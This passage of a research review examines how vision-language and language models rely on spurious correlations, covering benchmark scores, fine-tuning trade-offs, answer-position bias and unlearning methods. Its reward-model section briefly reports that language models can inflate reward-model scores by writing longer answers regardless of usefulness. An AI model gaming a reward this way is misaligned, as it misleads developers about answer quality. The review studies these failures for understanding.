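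All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original images. The best, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 35.0%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 31.9% and GPT-4o 17.3%. The best score on the generated images was 50.5%, by o4-mini. The same models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

GPT-4o's score is low because every case began as one of its mistakes. The other models' scores are more informative because they suggest that many of the same features mislead models from different companies. The benchmark doesn't show how often this happens, however. The 124 cases are about 0.2% of the original questions, and although the strict filters probably removed some genuine cases, the benchmark gives no evidence that such failures are common in everyday use.

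Telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about two points.

### Fine-tuning on varied correlations

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to resist misleading features in general. They fine-tuned two models on some of the cases and tested them on others, so the test correlations were new to the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

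| Fine-tuned on | New cases: Llama 3.2 | New cases: Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary questions: Llama 3.2 | Ordinary questions: Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

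Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on new cases but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may depend on shortcuts for much of their ordinary performance, so penalising shortcuts makes them worse overall. Based on these figures, the fine-tuning would raise average accuracy only if misleading cases made up more than about a quarter of the questions for Qwen, or 30% for Llama. It is therefore easier to justify when the goal is to improve worst-case accuracy rather than average accuracy.

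Another possible explanation for the trade-off is that the model learns to reject whatever answer the most striking feature points to, because that answer is wrong in every generated training image. This rule would work on new cases of the same kind but fail on ordinary images, where the striking feature usually points to the right answer. Similarly, training only on the "-90%" domain of Colored MNIST would reverse the model's use of colour instead of removing it.

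Part of the gain may also come from the position of the correct answers. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B was correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on 641 questions from other sources, and its SpuriVerse score rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. After they shuffled the answer options, the fine-tuned model scored 40.2% and the original model 39.8%, so nearly all of the apparent gain in robustness disappeared. If Yang and colleagues' training and test cases share the bias towards B, their fine-tuned models could have exploited it too. The bias can't explain the whole gain, since a score near 80% is well above what always answering B would achieve.

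Training Qwen2.5-VL on the same 641 questions lowered its score on the shuffled benchmark from 37.5% to 34.8%. Ye and colleagues got better results by restricting what the model could use. In their system, a language model without access to the image generates simple questions about it, such as how many people there are, for a vision-language model to answer. The vision-language model does not answer questions that call for interpretation. After reinforcement learning on the 641 questions, the system scored 53.8% with Qwen, compared with 47.4% for Qwen alone with step-by-step reasoning. On an ordinary benchmark, the system scored 76.4%, slightly below the 78.0% scored by the best version of Qwen alone.

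### Newer vision-language models

The models in these tests are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published SpuriVerse scores for the leading models of 2026. Newer models make fewer visual mistakes of some other kinds. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 to 31 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of three groups of tasks. But that benchmark does not isolate misleading correlations, so it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to SpuriVerse.

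There is more direct evidence from smaller open models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that report objects missing from an image because the background usually accompanies them. It tested several, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. One version of its method trains on two kinds of image:

- **Object without its usual background.** Training preserves the model's correct answers on these.
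- **Usual background without the object.** Training lowers the probability that the model reports the object.

The method consistently reduced such errors, and in most settings overall performance stayed the same or improved. The recent models therefore still depended on the background to some extent. The result also suggests that the large performance loss in the SpuriVerse fine-tuning experiment can be avoided, although the two studies used different tasks and training data.

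Both approaches require someone to find the correlations first. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which proposes a way to search for unexpected associations in vision-language models, describes this as an ongoing challenge because nobody knows in advance all the biases a model has learned. Pre-training makes the search harder in one respect, because a general model can answer questions about almost anything, whereas a classifier for cows and camels has only one label to check for misleading cues.

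### Language models

Researchers can fine-tune a pre-trained language model on a deliberate correlation and then change the correlation in the test. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, using the grammatical pattern of a sentence as the attribute. They used OLMo-2, a family of open language models pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The fine-tuning set had 21,606 examples, each linking two names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. Sentences about countries, for instance, said that one name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other.

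At test time, the researchers presented the same facts in the familiar pattern, in a paraphrase with a different structure, or in a pattern previously used for another subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | Familiar pattern | Paraphrase | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
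| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The larger models handled paraphrases much better, but they were not clearly better when patterns were paired with different subjects. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the results in the last column, because the models had seen those patterns during fine-tuning, only with other subjects. Meaning also had little influence on the answers. When Shaib and colleagues kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time.

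These figures probably overstate the failure. The sentences were deliberately neutral, so the pattern also indicated which fact each sentence was about. If a sentence says only that a person is associated with something, the missing word could be an occupation, a birthplace or a native language. A model that uses the pattern to choose among these is using real information, and the "correct" answer becomes ambiguous when the pattern changes.

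Shaib and colleagues also tested for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. In classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2 7B fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the instruction used synonyms within a pattern from another task. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The much larger Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on the second task, and its results on the tweets rose or fell depending on the wording.

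Cues in fine-tuning data do not always cause harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant cues to 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one data set, the correct answers included a date and the incorrect ones did not. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with two methods that learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. They tested 162 models on broader data.

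More contamination often lowered accuracy, but not always. In arithmetic, the methods that learn from comparisons did better than supervised fine-tuning, and higher contamination affected them little. On the document-question tasks with irrelevant words or dates, supervised fine-tuning did better, with accuracies of roughly 0.40 to 0.48 compared with 0.30 to 0.34. The design is milder than a reversed domain. A model that has learned to add needless dates can still answer correctly, whereas a classifier that relies on colour in the "-90%" domain is usually wrong.

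### Reward models

Learning from comparisons carries a similar risk when the attribute is a property of the answer. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. If people tend to prefer longer answers because these are often more complete, length predicts preference in the training data even though it isn't what the developers want. The language model can then raise its score by writing more, whether or not the extra text is useful. Optimising against the reward model thus weakens the correlation between length and quality that the reward model learned.

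Shuieh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which preference training taught models only to write longer answers. This can happen even without a separate reward model, since one of the methods they cite learns directly from preference comparisons. Models that grade answers about images have a related fault, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) calls "informativeness bias". In these cases the correlation shift comes from training rather than from a new hospital or country, because training changes the answers that the reward model or judge has to score.

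### Two readings of the evidence

The optimistic interpretation is that scale solves the problem by adding examples that break the correlations. Pre-training on drawings largely removed the difficulty with drawings, and pre-training on enough unusual scenes might do the same for backgrounds. This fits the earlier finding that vision-language models did not have the reversed accuracy pattern seen in other models on selected images from new domains. It also fits Llama 4 Maverick's small loss on one of the language tasks.

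On the pessimistic reading, a pre-trained model can use either the stable feature or the attribute, and each small, skewed fine-tuning set can make it favour the attribute again. A few thousand labelled scans from one hospital might be enough. The OLMo-2 experiment supports this reading, subject to the reservation about ambiguous sentences. So does the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions after fine-tuning on SpuriVerse.

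Both readings can be right, because they concern different causes of the dependence. When the attribute adds information about the label, as in Colored MNIST, better features cannot help a classifier fitted to the skewed labels. If a stable feature is enough to predict the label but the learning procedure neglects it, for instance because of simplicity bias, pre-training could help by making that feature easier to use. This has not always been enough, since the Waterbirds networks that needed last-layer retraining had already started from ImageNet features.

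A better test of scale would therefore use a task like Waterbirds. Researchers would take networks pre-trained on increasing amounts of data, excluding images like those in the test set, fit a classifier on top of each network using the same skewed labels, and measure accuracy on the rare combinations of bird and background. If accuracy rose towards that of a classifier fitted to balanced labels, scale would be removing the part of the dependence that comes from the learning procedure.
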